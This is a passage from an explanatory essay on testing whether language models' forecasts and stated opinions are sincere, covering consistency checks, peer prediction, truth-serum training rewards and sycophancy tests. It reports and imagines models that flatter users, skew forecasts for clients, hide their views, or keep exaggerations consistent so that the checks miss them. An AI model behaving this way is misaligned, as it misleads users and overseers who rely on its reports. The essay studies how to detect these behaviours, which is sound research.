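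But the comparison included at most 14 forecasters, and several were the same model with and without written reasoning. With so few, chance could easily produce a correlation anywhere between −0.5 and 0.5, so the −0.36 for negation is no reason to think that consistent forecasters do worse.

Paleka and colleagues also wrote 900 questions that resolve by or during 2028, such as whether Switzerland will hold a referendum on joining the European Union, and built 3,000 sets from them. GPT-4o failed 49% of the negation checks, 66% of the conditional checks and 7% of the implication checks. The dataset contains no outcomes for a model to memorise, so it should remain usable even if it ends up in training data, and a similar one could be written for 2040.

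### How recent models do

Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on share prices. They gave each model a company's last 60 daily returns and asked for the probability of an event on the next trading day. To define the events, they divided the possible returns into four ranges and took every combination of one, two or three ranges, which gave 14 events. They asked about each event in a fresh conversation, then used linear programming, a standard optimisation method, to find the most profitable Dutch book against all 14 answers. This method detects any inconsistency among those answers, whereas a list of separate checks could miss one.

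Every model was incoherent to some degree. The average profit per unit staked ranged from 0.002 for OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. A profit of 0.199 means that any coherent set of probabilities would differ from at least one of the stated figures by about 20 percentage points. Brier scores varied much less, from 0.197 to 0.216, but the rankings by profit and by Brier score largely agreed, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Some models' training data ran past the forecast dates, and any memory of the outcomes would have improved both scores.

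In one experiment, the researchers added a note from the person asking for the forecast to the prompt for GPT-OSS-120B, the most coherent of the 15 models. Most of the notes significantly increased incoherence, including "I had coffee this morning, by the way" and a remark that the person's phone battery was at 70%. Incoherence rose most, up to about ten times the original level, when the note said that the person felt optimistic or had a gut feeling of around 70%.

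One possible explanation is that the model shifts every answer towards the number or mood in the note, whichever event the question is about. If each answer moves a tenth of the way towards 70%, a forecast of 30% that an event will happen becomes 34%, while the forecast that it won't happen stays at 70%, so the two add up to 104%. A client's hopes could affect a forecast in the same way.

Forecasts for distant dates were less coherent. The average profit was 0.0080 for a day two years ahead, 0.0070 at five years and 0.0077 at ten, roughly four times the figure for the next day. Incoherence didn't grow between two years and ten, which is mildly encouraging for the treaty forecast. But these questions concerned a single day's share return, which is much simpler than the survival of a treaty.

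Nearly all of the incoherence disappeared when the model saw all 14 questions at once. Filbry and colleagues found a similar pattern when they gave three models 30 sets of related questions from ForecastBench. When they asked each question in a separate conversation, most models failed more than half of the sets for most of the rules tested. When they asked the questions in the same conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed three of the 30 sets and Gemma 4 failed one.

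People who want usable forecasts should therefore ask related questions together, but a tester interested in sincerity should ask them in separate conversations. A model that has access to its earlier answers can make new ones fit, whether or not the earlier ones were sincere. Across separate conversations, its answers will agree only if something common to all of them, such as a stable estimate, produces them.

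### What inconsistency says about sincerity

Fluri and colleagues suggested that consistency tests might help to detect lies, on the assumption that it's easier to be consistent when telling the truth. To show how much such tests can detect, the next table gives five imaginary models' answers to the treaty question and its negation.

| Model | In force in 2040 | Not in force in 2040 | Negation check |
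|---|---|---|---|
| Holds 30% and says so | 30% | 70% | Passes |
| Holds 30% but exaggerates when asked about survival | 45% | 70% | Fails |
| Holds 30% but exaggerates in both answers | 45% | 55% | Passes |
| Has no view and leans towards whatever the question mentions | 60% | 60% | Fails |
| Has no view and always says 50% | 50% | 50% | Passes |

Two of the three models that pass give forecasts that don't show what they believe about the treaty. The model that says 45% and 55% got the second number by subtracting its exaggerated forecast from 100%, which is easy to do. As Paleka and colleagues point out, a model that answers 50% to everything also passes the paraphrase and expected evidence checks. Their threshold also allows small exaggerations, so a model that believed the probability was 30% could say 39%, give the negation 70%, and still pass.

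A failure doesn't prove insincerity either. It may come from randomness in sampling, though this seems to be a minor cause. When Fluri and colleagues asked the same question four times in identical words, random variation accounted for less than a fifth of the strong violations they had found with paraphrases. Andrews and Sarkar found that GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer on all five attempts for 95% of questions, even though its answers to different questions were inconsistent with each other.

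A more likely cause is that the model has no settled view. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) proves that ordinary training on text can produce inconsistent forecasts even if it works perfectly. Suppose half of the writers in the training data say the treaty will survive, half say it won't, and the two groups write in different styles. If 80% of the people who write in one style are optimists, a model asked in that style should say the treaty will survive 80% of the time. Asked in the other style, it should say so 20% of the time. Both are correct predictions of what such a writer would say next, and more data won't make them agree. But neither is the model's own estimate of the treaty's chances, so it would be a mistake to call either answer a lie.

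Comparing answers across wordings and clients, as in the earlier treaty test, helps to distinguish these causes. If the forecasts disagree across neutral wordings, the model probably has no settled credence to misreport. Insincerity is the better explanation if the forecasts agree across neutral wordings but change when the client has a stake in the answer.

### Catching an exaggeration that fits its own negation

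The expected evidence rule offers a way to expose the model that says 45% and 55%. The tester asks about the treaty, and then, in separate conversations, asks three questions that lead up to it. Suppose the model gives these answers:

- The largest member will renew by the end of 2027: 40%.
- The treaty will be in force in 2040 if that member renews: 60%.
- The treaty will be in force in 2040 if it doesn't: 10%.

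These answers imply a forecast of 30%, but the model's forecast is 45%. If the model changed only its first answer, it would have to put the chance of renewal at 70% to be consistent with 45%. The renewal forecast resolves in about a year, and if the model regularly overstated such chances, its calibration would eventually show it. Consistency checks can thus link a forecast that nobody can score until 2040 to others that people can score much sooner.

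Comparing the answers given to different clients would miss a model that inflates its forecast for everyone. The expected evidence check would catch it if training had changed the model's headline forecast but not its answers to the narrower questions. If training had changed those answers too, the check would find nothing.

Models often fail these checks on questions in which nobody has an interest, so one gap of 15 points is weak evidence of insincerity. The tester can run the same procedure on, say, 25 treaties that the client wants to survive and, as a baseline, 25 that no client cares about. If the gap varies by about 10 points from one treaty to the next, the average over 25 will typically be off by about 2 points. An average overstatement of 15 points on the client's treaties, and close to none on the others, would be hard to explain as noise.

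Testers need to choose the related questions carefully, because a model might sincerely misjudge a complicated conditional question, and the gap would then reflect poor reasoning rather than insincerity. They also have to work with small groups of questions. Dragonevskiy notes that deciding whether a large set of claims is fully coherent is NP-complete, so no known method does it efficiently in general.

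### Forcing forecasts to agree

If accurate forecasters tend to be consistent, making a forecaster more consistent might be expected to make it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o mini. For each question, their program generated a related one, collected both forecasts, and replaced the original with the figure that a trader exploiting the inconsistency would have moved it to. The program could repeat the process on its own results. These are the figures for the news questions after four rounds:

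| Check the program enforced | Failures on that check | Failures on the conditional check | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 88% | 0.185 |
| Negation | 43% → 9% | 96% | 0.201 |
| Paraphrase | 27% → 3% | 95% | 0.175 |
| Expected evidence | 27% → 20% | 87% | 0.173 |

Enforcing negation made the model much better at negation but worse at several other things. Its failure rate on conjunctions rose from 20% to 65%, and its forecasts became less accurate. Fluri and colleagues had seen a similar trade-off when they told GPT-4 to consider the opposite question before answering. Strong negation violations fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but strong paraphrase violations rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

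Paleka and colleagues concluded that forcing consistency on one check didn't reliably improve results on the other checks or the accuracy of the forecasts. That is fair overall, but it slightly understates the results of the expected evidence version, whose average violation fell on all ten checks. Its gain in accuracy was small and could be due to chance.

Removing a contradiction can make a forecast worse, even though a mathematical guarantee appears to rule this out. Dragonevskiy extends an older proof that moving an incoherent set of forecasts to the nearest coherent set improves (lowers) its total Brier score whatever happens. For the treaty, this changes the forecasts from 0.45 for survival and 0.70 for lapse to 0.375 and 0.625. The total score then falls from 0.7925 to 0.78125 if the treaty survives, and from 0.2925 to 0.28125 if it lapses.

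But the guarantee covers only the total loss, so it doesn't protect someone who cares only about the original question. If the treaty survives, the loss on the treaty forecast rises from 0.3025 to about 0.39, and the improvement in the total comes entirely from the forecast of the negation. The nearest coherent figure also need not match the model's credence. Here it is 37.5%, but the model's credence was 30%.

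### Training models to be coherent

Several proposals from 2026 would build coherence into training. In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) suggests using the size of the best Dutch book as a penalty. A developer can generate thousands of related questions, and the penalty needs no outcomes or human ratings. It also detects any incoherence among the answers, because by de Finetti's theorem a penalty of zero means that some probability distribution fits them all. Andrews stresses that this distribution could still be terrible, so the penalty can only supplement other training signals.

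Dragonevskiy tried a version of this on a small open model, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. An imaginary trader looked for bets against the model's probabilities, and training penalised the model for the trader's guaranteed profit. On pairs of new statements and their negations, the typical profit was 0.003 per unit staked, compared with 0.331 for a model trained only to answer factual questions.

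Two of the four training runs achieved this by sacrificing accuracy. Dragonevskiy found that a model could do so either by giving everything a probability of about 50% or by stating extreme probabilities that agreed with each other but had little to do with the facts.

Adding a Brier penalty on statements whose truth was known largely solved the problem. Eight of ten runs met the standard for stability, the typical profit on negations fell to 0.0015, and the models answered 85% of new factual questions correctly, slightly more than the comparison models did. The Brier penalty alone cut the profit on negations from 0.282 to 0.118. With the same settings, one of four runs on a larger model still collapsed, although small adjustments seemed to help.

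These experiments also exposed a weakness in the measure. Before the extra training, the larger model was already almost perfectly coherent on many questions, but it gave probabilities near 0% or 100% on most of them. A forecaster who is certain about everything is immune to Dutch books as long as the forecasts don't contradict each other, no matter how many of them are wrong.

Training a model to forecast accurately may also make its forecasts more coherent. Andrews notes that the models in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* had fewer violations on Paleka and colleagues' checks after training that rewarded accurate forecasts of real events but did not explicitly reward consistency. Rewarding accuracy seems safer than using a coherence penalty alone, because a model can't earn the accuracy reward by answering 50% every time.

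Coherence training could help with sincerity by giving a model a credence to report, which it lacks if its answers change with the wording. But the training wouldn't encourage the model to report that credence to a client who wants to hear something else. It would also make insincerity harder to detect. A model that has learned to keep its forecasts consistent, but still skews them to please the client, may raise the chance of renewal to 70% so that it fits the 45% it gave for the treaty.

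## Scoring answers by how other respondents answer

Proper scoring rules need an outcome, so they can't score opinions on whether cities should charge drivers, which no outcome will settle. Economists have found ways to reward sincere answers without an outcome, by scoring each person's answer against other people's answers. Lehmann (2025), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, reviews more than 25 of these schemes. They could help with reports of side effects only the patient can feel, the results of a policy a government decided against, and forecasts whose outcomes nobody now alive will see. Where the truth is available, Lehmann prefers to score answers against it, because a respondent's best answer then doesn't depend on what everyone else says.

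### From rewarding agreement to peer prediction

The simplest scheme pays people for agreeing. In a 2004 computer game that Lehmann describes, two players saw the same picture and earned a reward if they gave it the same label. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx does better to type "lynx", since her partner probably won't know the species. Similarly, if people were paid for giving the same answer about whether they support road charges, opponents who expected most people to say yes would say yes too.

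Peer prediction, which Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser introduced in 2005, instead pays respondents according to how well their answers predict someone else's. Suppose the organiser of a survey knows that a supporter of road charges should expect another respondent to say yes 70% of the time, while an opponent should expect 40%. The organiser treats "yes" as a forecast of 70% and "no" as a forecast of 40%, and gives each forecast a Brier score after seeing the other respondent's answer. A supporter expects a loss of 0.21 if she says yes and 0.30 if she says no. An opponent expects a loss of 0.24 if she says no and 0.33 if she says yes. Both do best by answering sincerely if the other respondent does too. However, the organiser has to know the 70% and the 40% in advance.

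### The Bayesian Truth Serum

The behavioural economist Dražen Prelec removed that requirement in 2004 with the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each respondent answers the question and predicts what share of respondents will give each answer. Her answer scores well if it is more common than respondents predicted.

Let x_k be the share of respondents who give answer k, and m_k the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share (multiply the n predictions together and take the nth root). A respondent who answers k, and predicts a share q_j for each possible answer j, scores

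ln(x_k / m_k) + α Σ x_j ln(q_j / x_j)

The term before the plus sign is the information score, which is positive if her answer is more common than predicted. The sum after it is the prediction score, which works like the logarithmic scoring rule with other people's answers as the outcome. It is zero if her predictions match the actual shares and negative otherwise. The number α sets how much the predictions count. If α is 1, all respondents' scores add up to zero.

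Suppose 60 of 100 respondents say yes to road charges, and everyone predicted that 75% would:

| | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Actual share | 60% | 40% |
| Predicted share | 75% | 25% |
| Information score | ln(0.60/0.75) = −0.22 | ln(0.40/0.25) = 0.47 |
| Prediction score (α = 1) | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Total | −0.28 | 0.42 |

The 40 people who said no get higher scores although they are in the minority. Any of them who privately favour road charges get the same score as the rest, so the truth serum, like a proper scoring rule, can encourage sincerity but can't detect it.

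### Why a sincere respondent expects to gain

The scheme relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence about other people's. Suppose everyone knows that support for road charges is either 60% or 80%, and thinks the two equally likely before considering their own view. Opponents are twice as common at 60% support as at 80%, so an opponent thinks there is a two-thirds chance that support is 60%. She predicts that 67% of respondents will say yes, while a supporter predicts 71%.

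The opponent therefore knows that she is in the minority. But she also thinks that most other respondents are supporters, who will predict slightly too much support, so she expects "no" to be more common than people predicted. With many respondents, all of them sincere apart perhaps from her, these are the expected information scores:

| Her real opinion | If she says yes | If she says no |
|---|---|---|
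| Supports road charges | 0.01 | −0.10 |
| Opposes them | −0.06 | 0.05 |

Her answer has almost no effect on her prediction score, so she does best by giving her real opinion. A scheme that rewarded agreement would have given her an incentive to say yes.

This argument holds only if respondents start with the same beliefs about how opinion might be divided, and differ only because each knows her own view. Someone who thinks that everybody else badly underestimates support for road charges would expect to score better by saying yes, whatever her opinion. There also have to be many respondents, and how many depends on beliefs that the organiser doesn't know. Finally, a respondent's own opinion has to affect her prediction of other people's. If a reliable poll had just been published, supporters and opponents would make nearly the same predictions, and the reward for sincerity would almost disappear.

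There isn't much evidence that these schemes work on people. Lehmann calls the evidence sparse and weak, and blames the complexity of the schemes, since an incentive has no effect on people who don't understand it. Some results are encouraging. *Measuring the prevalence of questionable research practices with incentives for truth telling* (John, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2012) found that such incentives made researchers more likely to admit to questionable practices, especially the less defensible ones.

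Lehmann also describes a trial in which Karger and colleagues told one group of forecasters that they would earn most by predicting what superforecasters had said. This group's forecasts were more accurate than those of people with no incentive. A tester could score the treaty forecast against superforecasters' answers long before 2040. But this method rewards a model for giving the answer it expects from superforecasters, even when its own forecast is different.

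### Peer prediction with a very small expert

The complexity of a scoring formula matters less for a language model, because training on the score changes the model whether or not it understands the formula. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) adapted peer prediction to long written answers. Several models, the participants, answer the same question. A separate model, the expert, calculates the probability of one participant's answer before and after reading another participant's answer. The participant whose answer the expert read earns the natural logarithm of the later probability divided by the earlier one. If its answer doubles the probability, it earns ln 2, or about 0.69. The rationale is that an honest, well-informed answer helps to predict what others will say, including their mistakes.

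To test this as a training method, Qiu and colleagues made an 8-billion-parameter Llama model less truthful by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then had four copies of Llama answer questions, one of them with instructions to deceive, and ranked the answers by peer prediction. Training on 120,000 pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring answers recovered most of the lost accuracy. The expert had only 135 million parameters, but this worked better than having a 7-billion-parameter model judge the answers directly.

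An expert this weak can't work out the answers itself, so its predictions depend heavily on the answers it is given, and a misleading answer harms them more than it would a stronger expert's. Judges did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, whereas peer prediction still worked when the size gap was more than a hundredfold. A strong judge is still better if one is available. The correlation between scores and the correctness of individual answers was 0.19 for peer prediction with a 0.5-billion-parameter expert, −0.16 with a 7-billion-parameter expert, and 0.24 for a 7-billion-parameter judge.

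The scores are also noisy. In tests that paired an honest and a deceptive version of the same model, the honest version scored higher on 44% to 81% of questions, depending on the models. That is often accurate enough for training on thousands of answers, but not for deciding whether a particular answer was sincere.

### The truth serum as a training reward

In *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) used the Bayesian Truth Serum to train a model not to defer to users' opinions. They wrote 1,000 true-or-false questions, each with a user's stated opinion about the answer. For each training question, they sampled 64 responses from SmolLM3-3B, a small open model, and treated them as 64 respondents. Each response included an answer and a prediction of how many people would say "true". They used the truth-serum score as the reward and never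 used the correct answers in training.

On 100 new questions, adding the user's opinion changed the model's answer 23% of the time before training and 4% of the time afterwards. Accuracy with the opinion added rose from 80% to 93%, while accuracy without it fell by 2 points. Directly rewarding correct answers reduced the changes to 5%. Training on ready-made examples with correct answers reduced them to 1%, using about one eightieth of the computing power. The truth serum therefore makes sense mainly where nobody has the answers.

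The researchers also tried three related schemes:

| Scheme | How an answer earns its reward | Pays more for rarer answers? | Change in how often answers changed | Change in accuracy under pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Truth Serum | By being more common than the group predicted | Yes | −19 points | +13 points |
| Peer Truth Serum | By matching another response, with a larger reward if that answer has been rare | Yes | −15 points | +14 points |
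| Robust Bayesian Truth Serum | By making one response's prediction a better guide to another's answer | No | +11 points | −13 points |
| Randomized Robust version | The same, with a fixed total reward for the group | No | 0 points | −5 points |

Under Peer Truth Serum, respondents don't have to predict others' answers. They score points when their answer matches another respondent's, and more points if that answer has been rare in the past. If 75% of past answers to a question were "yes", a match on "yes" might score 1/0.75, or 1.33, and a match on "no" might score 1/0.25, or 4.

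The robust version has the stronger theoretical guarantee, since sincere answers earn the highest expected score in groups as small as three, but it made the model worse. Mytsyk and colleagues suggest that the extra reward for rarer answers is what matters. They acknowledge that noise could also explain the result, because the robust schemes compare each response with only one or two others, which makes their rewards much noisier than a score based on all 64.

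Training on the prediction score alone, which ignores the model's answer, still reduced the changes by 14 points, which doesn't fit the theory. On the same test, Llama, Qwen and Gemma models showed no significant improvement. The researchers ran each experiment only once. The reward clearly helped SmolLM3, but it's uncertain whether it did so by making sincere answers score higher.

### From factual questions to opinions

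Both studies trained models without using correct answers, but nearly all of their questions had correct answers. Qiu and colleagues drew 37,079 questions from tests of mathematics, science, law and other subjects, and used the answer keys only to measure accuracy. Across sets of questions, the correlation between their scores and accuracy was 0.82 in biology and 0.80 in mathematics, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. The researchers suspect that models share fewer starting assumptions outside the sciences. If so, the method would probably be less reliable for questions about road charges than for algebra.

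Mytsyk and colleagues came closest to testing opinions with a set of five-turn debates that had no right answers. They measured how long a model kept to its first answer while a user disagreed. On a measure that pooled these debates with two other kinds of conversation, all five models held out longer after training. But the debates measure firmness more than sincerity, because a model can do well by repeating its first answer whether or not it believes that answer.

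Using questions with known answers also helped the researchers catch a serious failure. In two of the training runs, the model began giving the same answer to every question. User pressure then never changed its answer, which looked like a perfect result, but accuracy had fallen to about 50%. For road charges, there is no accuracy figure to reveal this failure. A tester could use a negation check instead, since a model that says yes to everything will also agree that cities shouldn't charge drivers.

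### When every respondent misleads

Sincerity is a respondent's best policy under the truth serum only if enough others are sincere. If all 100 people in the road-charge survey reverse both their answers and their predictions, 60 say no, 40 say yes, and everyone predicts 75% no. Each person gets the same score as before. Mytsyk and colleagues prove that in a large group no shared rule for choosing answers gives a higher average information score than sincerity, but on a yes-or-no question this complete reversal ties with it. They consider reversal an unlikely result of training, because an ordinary assistant starts out mostly sincere and any mixture of the two policies scores worse.

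Unanimity is a more realistic problem. If all 64 responses say yes and predict that 100% will, every response scores zero, and training on these equal scores doesn't change the model.

Flattery can also score well if the predictions underestimate it. Suppose a user campaigns for road charges and 80% of the responses agree with her, though the predicted share was only 60%. "Yes" scores ln(0.80/0.60), or 0.29, and "no" scores ln(0.20/0.40), or −0.69, so training makes the flattery more common. The prediction score is supposed to correct this by training the model to predict the flattery. Mytsyk and colleagues therefore predicted that answer changes would increase early in training and then decline, and they saw this in four of five runs. When they removed the prediction score, the model eventually gave the same answer to every question.

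Qiu and colleagues found a similar weakness. With four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, honest answers scored higher than deceptive ones when one participant was deceptive, but lower when two or three were. Results were better with a much smaller expert, although they were mixed when three of the four participants were deceptive.

### Whether models count as separate respondents

The 64 responses in the truth-serum study came from one model with one prompt, so they differ only through random sampling. Mytsyk and colleagues argue that this is enough for the method to work. Training fixes the model's distribution over answers, each response is like one draw from it, and no single response has access to the whole distribution. The responses therefore share a prior almost automatically, which a group of people would not.

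This arrangement is weak because the responses also share everything the model learned in training. If a developer has trained it to favour road charges, most of the 64 responses will favour them, and that will count as the model's own view when the reward is calculated. The method also needs some disagreement among the responses, and there is none when the model gives the same answer 64 times. Another difference from Prelec's scheme is that the prompt asked how many *people* would say "true", while the reward compared that figure with the model's own responses.

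Using different models helps less than one might expect. In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) asked five open models yes-or-no questions about facts, common sense, expert knowledge and future events, putting each question to each model 25 times. They combined the 125 answers to each question in five ways, including majority voting and weighting by confidence. None of the methods was consistently more accurate than a single answer, and none did better than chance on the forecasts.

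One of the five methods, the "surprisingly popular" rule, picks whichever answer is more common than respondents predicted, which is also what the truth serum's information score rewards. It can work well with people. Suppose 80% of respondents think that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, while the other 20% know that it is Harrisburg and that many people get this wrong. If respondents predict, on average, that 92% will say Philadelphia, then Harrisburg is more common than predicted, and the rule correctly picks it. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that groups of models rarely contain a minority that both answers correctly and predicts the majority's mistake.

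They also report that on 35 expert-level questions, choosing the opposite of what the rule picked was right 80% of the time. This probably reflects the questions more than the rule. The models' individual answers were right only 10–28% of the time, so reversing almost any method's choices would have worked well. *On The Truthfulness of 'Surprisingly Likely' Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) found better results on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, where surprisingly likely answers were more truthful.

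Voting fails mainly because the models make the same mistakes. On 53% of the mathematics problems that more than one model got wrong, they gave the same wrong answer. Some of this agreement comes from shared training data, but not all of it. When Denisov-Blanch and colleagues showed models strings of random characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D, some pairs of models still agreed more often than chance would explain, with a correlation of up to 0.35.

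*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) cites a standard formula from survey research for the effect of correlated errors. If the errors of n respondents have a pairwise correlation of ρ, the respondents are equivalent to only n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.35, 100 models would be equivalent to fewer than three independent ones. More capable models tend to have more correlated errors, so the problem may get worse as models improve.

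Denisov-Blanch and colleagues used the answers to look for the truth and didn't train anything on them, so their results don't contradict those of Mytsyk and colleagues. Shared errors also matter less for sincerity than for truth. If five models learned the same mistaken claim about traffic from the same web pages, they all hold it and are sincere when they repeat it. Shared habits of misreporting are more dangerous. Suppose the developers of all five trained them not to take sides on road charges. Each model says charges have advantages and drawbacks, and predicts the others will say the same. All five score zero, whether they have no view or are concealing one.

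## Testing opinions and value statements

A sincere forecast reports the probability the model assigns to an event. It is less clear what a sincere value statement reports, because philosophers disagree about what statements such as "cities should charge drivers to enter their centres" express.

### What a value statement reports

On one view, the road-charge opinion expresses a belief that charging is the right policy, and a speaker is sincere if she has that belief. Expressivists think that moral language mainly expresses attitudes rather than describing facts. For them, the statement is closer to "Hurrah for road charges", and a sincere speaker must favour them. As Eriksson points out, "Hurrah" can be sincere or insincere even though it can't be true or false.

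Ridge (2006), in *Sincerity and Expressivism*, rejects Searle's condition because people can be mistaken about themselves, as Michael was about cherries. He proposes that a speaker is sincere if she believes she has the state she believes her words express. Eriksson illustrates this with Elvis, who thinks "Sorry" expresses shame, though it conventionally expresses regret. After offending Priscilla, Elvis feels ashamed but not regretful, so he says "Sorry". He is sincere by Ridge's account. A model might resemble Elvis if it had learned to use "I think" to introduce whatever most experts think.

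A tester doesn't have to choose between these accounts before starting. Whether a model's words express a belief or an attitude, something fairly stable in the model should correspond to them and show up in what else it says and does. The accounts differ mainly when a model's words and choices conflict. If a model says it favours charges but always advises against them, it may be misreporting its attitude or mistaken about it, and Ridge would call the mistaken model sincere.

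### Rewording the question and reversing the options

The tester starts with a forced choice between "A: cities should charge drivers" and "B: cities should not". She asks the question many times in fresh conversations, swapping the options half the time. She then repeats this with several neutral rewordings, including some in which "no" is the answer that favours charges. *Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) used ten paraphrases of each general question.

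The order of the options can matter a lot. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, had 20 models choose which of two questions to answer. Six favoured either the first or the second question so strongly that they would pick it at least 76% of the time if the two were equally attractive.

Researchers usually average a model's answers across the two orders of the options, which can hide how much the order affects them. A model that picks road charges 62% of the time when they come first and 58% when they come second averages 60%. A model that picks them 90% and 30% of the time has the same average, but its answers depend far more on the order than on any opinion.

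As with forecasts, answers that flip with the order or with neutral rewording suggest that the model has no settled view. Answers that change only with loaded wordings, such as "a tax on working motorists" and "a clean-air charge", suggest insincerity, because the model can infer from those wordings what the questioner wants to hear. But the model may also interpret the two wordings as different policies, so the tester should describe the same charge in both versions.

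### Removing the forced choice

A forced-choice question gets an answer even from a model with no preference, so the tester asks again and allows replies such as "it depends" and "I'd rather not take sides".

Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, measured how much this changes the results for 24 models. They ranked each model's stated preferences (what it says it prefers) by having it compare 16 values, such as privacy and truthfulness, in the abstract. They ranked its revealed preferences (what its choices show) using 3,000 dilemmas in which the values conflicted. They then calculated the correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 if they are identical and around 0 if they are unrelated.

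| Abstract comparisons | Dilemmas | Correlation between the rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Forced choice | Varied widely; about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Neutral answers allowed | Forced choice | Much higher across models; about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Neutral answers allowed | Neutral answers allowed | Near zero or negative for many models |

When the models were allowed to give neutral answers to the abstract comparisons, they did so between 48% and 100% of the time. The researchers left these answers out of the rankings, and the remaining preferences, which were presumably stronger, matched the choices in the dilemmas better. So part of the gap between models' stated preferences and their choices comes from making them state preferences they don't have.

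The last row of the table mostly reflects a shortage of data rather than inconsistency. If a model's answer is "it depends" both about privacy in general and in each dilemma, its answers are consistent but include too few choices to build a ranking from.

"It depends" may also be the model's real opinion about road charges. The tester should ask what it depends on and then vary that condition. If the model says that charges make sense only where the buses are good, it should recommend them more often for cities with good buses. Recommendations that follow no pattern suggest that it has no settled view. If it favours charges whatever the buses are like, the stated condition isn't guiding its recommendations, and the model may be using it to avoid admitting its opinion.

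Some models avoid taking sides on general questions. Gu and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet stayed neutral on 84% of theirs, even though the questions required a choice, but it did choose in concrete scenarios. They attributed the neutrality to shallow training designed to avoid criticism, and left Claude out of their main comparison.

A refusal to give an opinion can also be a sincere policy. A judge who won't discuss her politics at dinner isn't deceiving anyone, because she hasn't claimed to have no politics. A model that says "I'd rather not take sides" is stating a policy, and the tester can check whether it applies that policy to all users and to causes on both the left and the right. A model that says "I have no view on road charges" is making a claim about itself. If it then recommends charges in 36 of 40 evenly balanced cases, the claim is either insincere or mistaken.

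Claims of neutrality should be checked in this way too. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) read some of the advice that models gave when free to hedge. The replies were often non-committal, but many of the models still had an inclination that a user could draw out.

### Changing the user's politics

Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with users or tell them what they want to hear. The tester can look for it using the design of the treaty test, which compared forecasts for clients with different interests. One user mentions volunteering for a campaign in favour of road charges, another for a campaign against them, and a third at an animal shelter.

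The users state their positions without giving reasons, because a good argument might change the model's sincere opinion. The tester also asks for the model's opinion rather than what the user should support, because sincere advice about what to support could depend on the user's values.

The next table gives results for three imaginary models, as the share of replies that favour charges:

| Model | Shelter volunteer | Supporter of charges | Opponent of charges | Effect of neutral rewording |
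|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds a view and states it | 85% | 87% | 84% | Small |
| Holds a view but flatters | 85% | 97% | 35% | Small |
| Has no settled view | 50% | 90% | 12% | Large |

The last two models are both sycophantic, and a tester who saw only the campaigners' conversations would struggle to tell them apart. One has a steady opinion when the user shows no preference, so its replies to opponents are probably insincere. The other has no settled view to hide, but a user who takes its agreement as independent support will still be misled.

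The tester should also record how often the model avoids giving each user an opinion. Wang and colleagues found that all 20 of their models tended to avoid questions whose honest answers the asker would probably not welcome, which they call "covert sycophancy". On their rating scale, the effect meant that a model would choose such a question over an otherwise similar one only about 14% of the time. A model with this tendency might share its opinion with most supporters of road charges but few opponents, and a test that scored only the opinions it gave would miss this because none of them were misstated.

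That result needs some caution because the models themselves labelled which questions had unwelcome answers, and they agreed only moderately on the labels. They were also choosing between two questions, and may behave differently when a user asks only one.

People seem to notice sycophancy. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) compared a language model's advice on how much to give to charity with advice from humans. Participants rated the model's advice as more aligned with their initial opinion and more reassuring, by 0.63 standard deviations. The model also shared its own donation preferences more often than the human advisers did. But these ratings are impressions, so to show that the model adjusted its stated preferences, researchers would have to compare what it told people who started from different positions.

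The evidence is firmer on factual questions, where the small model that Mytsyk and colleagues studied often deferred to users' opinions before its truth-serum training. Opinion questions have no correct answer for a model to stick to, so a tester shouldn't assume that its answers to them are any more stable.

### Asking for a longer answer

Most tests of a model's opinions use one-word or one-letter answers, although ordinary users get paragraphs. In *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, Nair and Wang (2025) compared the values that five families of small open models expressed in short and long answers. For short answers, the models chose between two actions in 1,360 everyday dilemmas, such as whether someone should disclose an illness. Each action came with a list of the values it served, so the researchers could work out which values the models favoured. For long answers, the models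 wrote 5, 10 or 20 arguments, starting with those that reflected their most important values. GPT-4o identified the values in each argument, and the researchers treated values that tended to appear early as preferred.

Preferences in short and long answers were only weakly correlated. Answers with 5 arguments also matched longer ones poorly, though answers with 10 and 20 arguments were more alike. Training the models as assistants improved consistency only modestly. The long answers were less stable on social and political questions than on everyday dilemmas, which suggests that a model's opinions on subjects like road charges may also be unstable.

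Some of the mismatch probably comes from the method. Choosing an action and ordering a list of arguments are different tasks, and a person might open an essay with her most persuasive argument rather than the one she cares about most. The models had only 7 to 9 billion parameters, so these results may not apply to current assistants.

For the road-charge opinion, the tester can avoid this problem by comparing conclusions. She asks for one word, a paragraph and a full essay, and has a second model record which side each answer supports. If the essays reach different conclusions from one run to the next, the model probably has no settled view. If the one-word answers consistently favour charges and the essays consistently oppose them, working through the arguments may have changed the model's conclusion. She can check by letting it reason privately before it gives a one-word answer. If that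 answer still favours charges, the model's stated view depends on the format, and insincerity becomes more likely.

### Comparing the statement with choices in concrete cases

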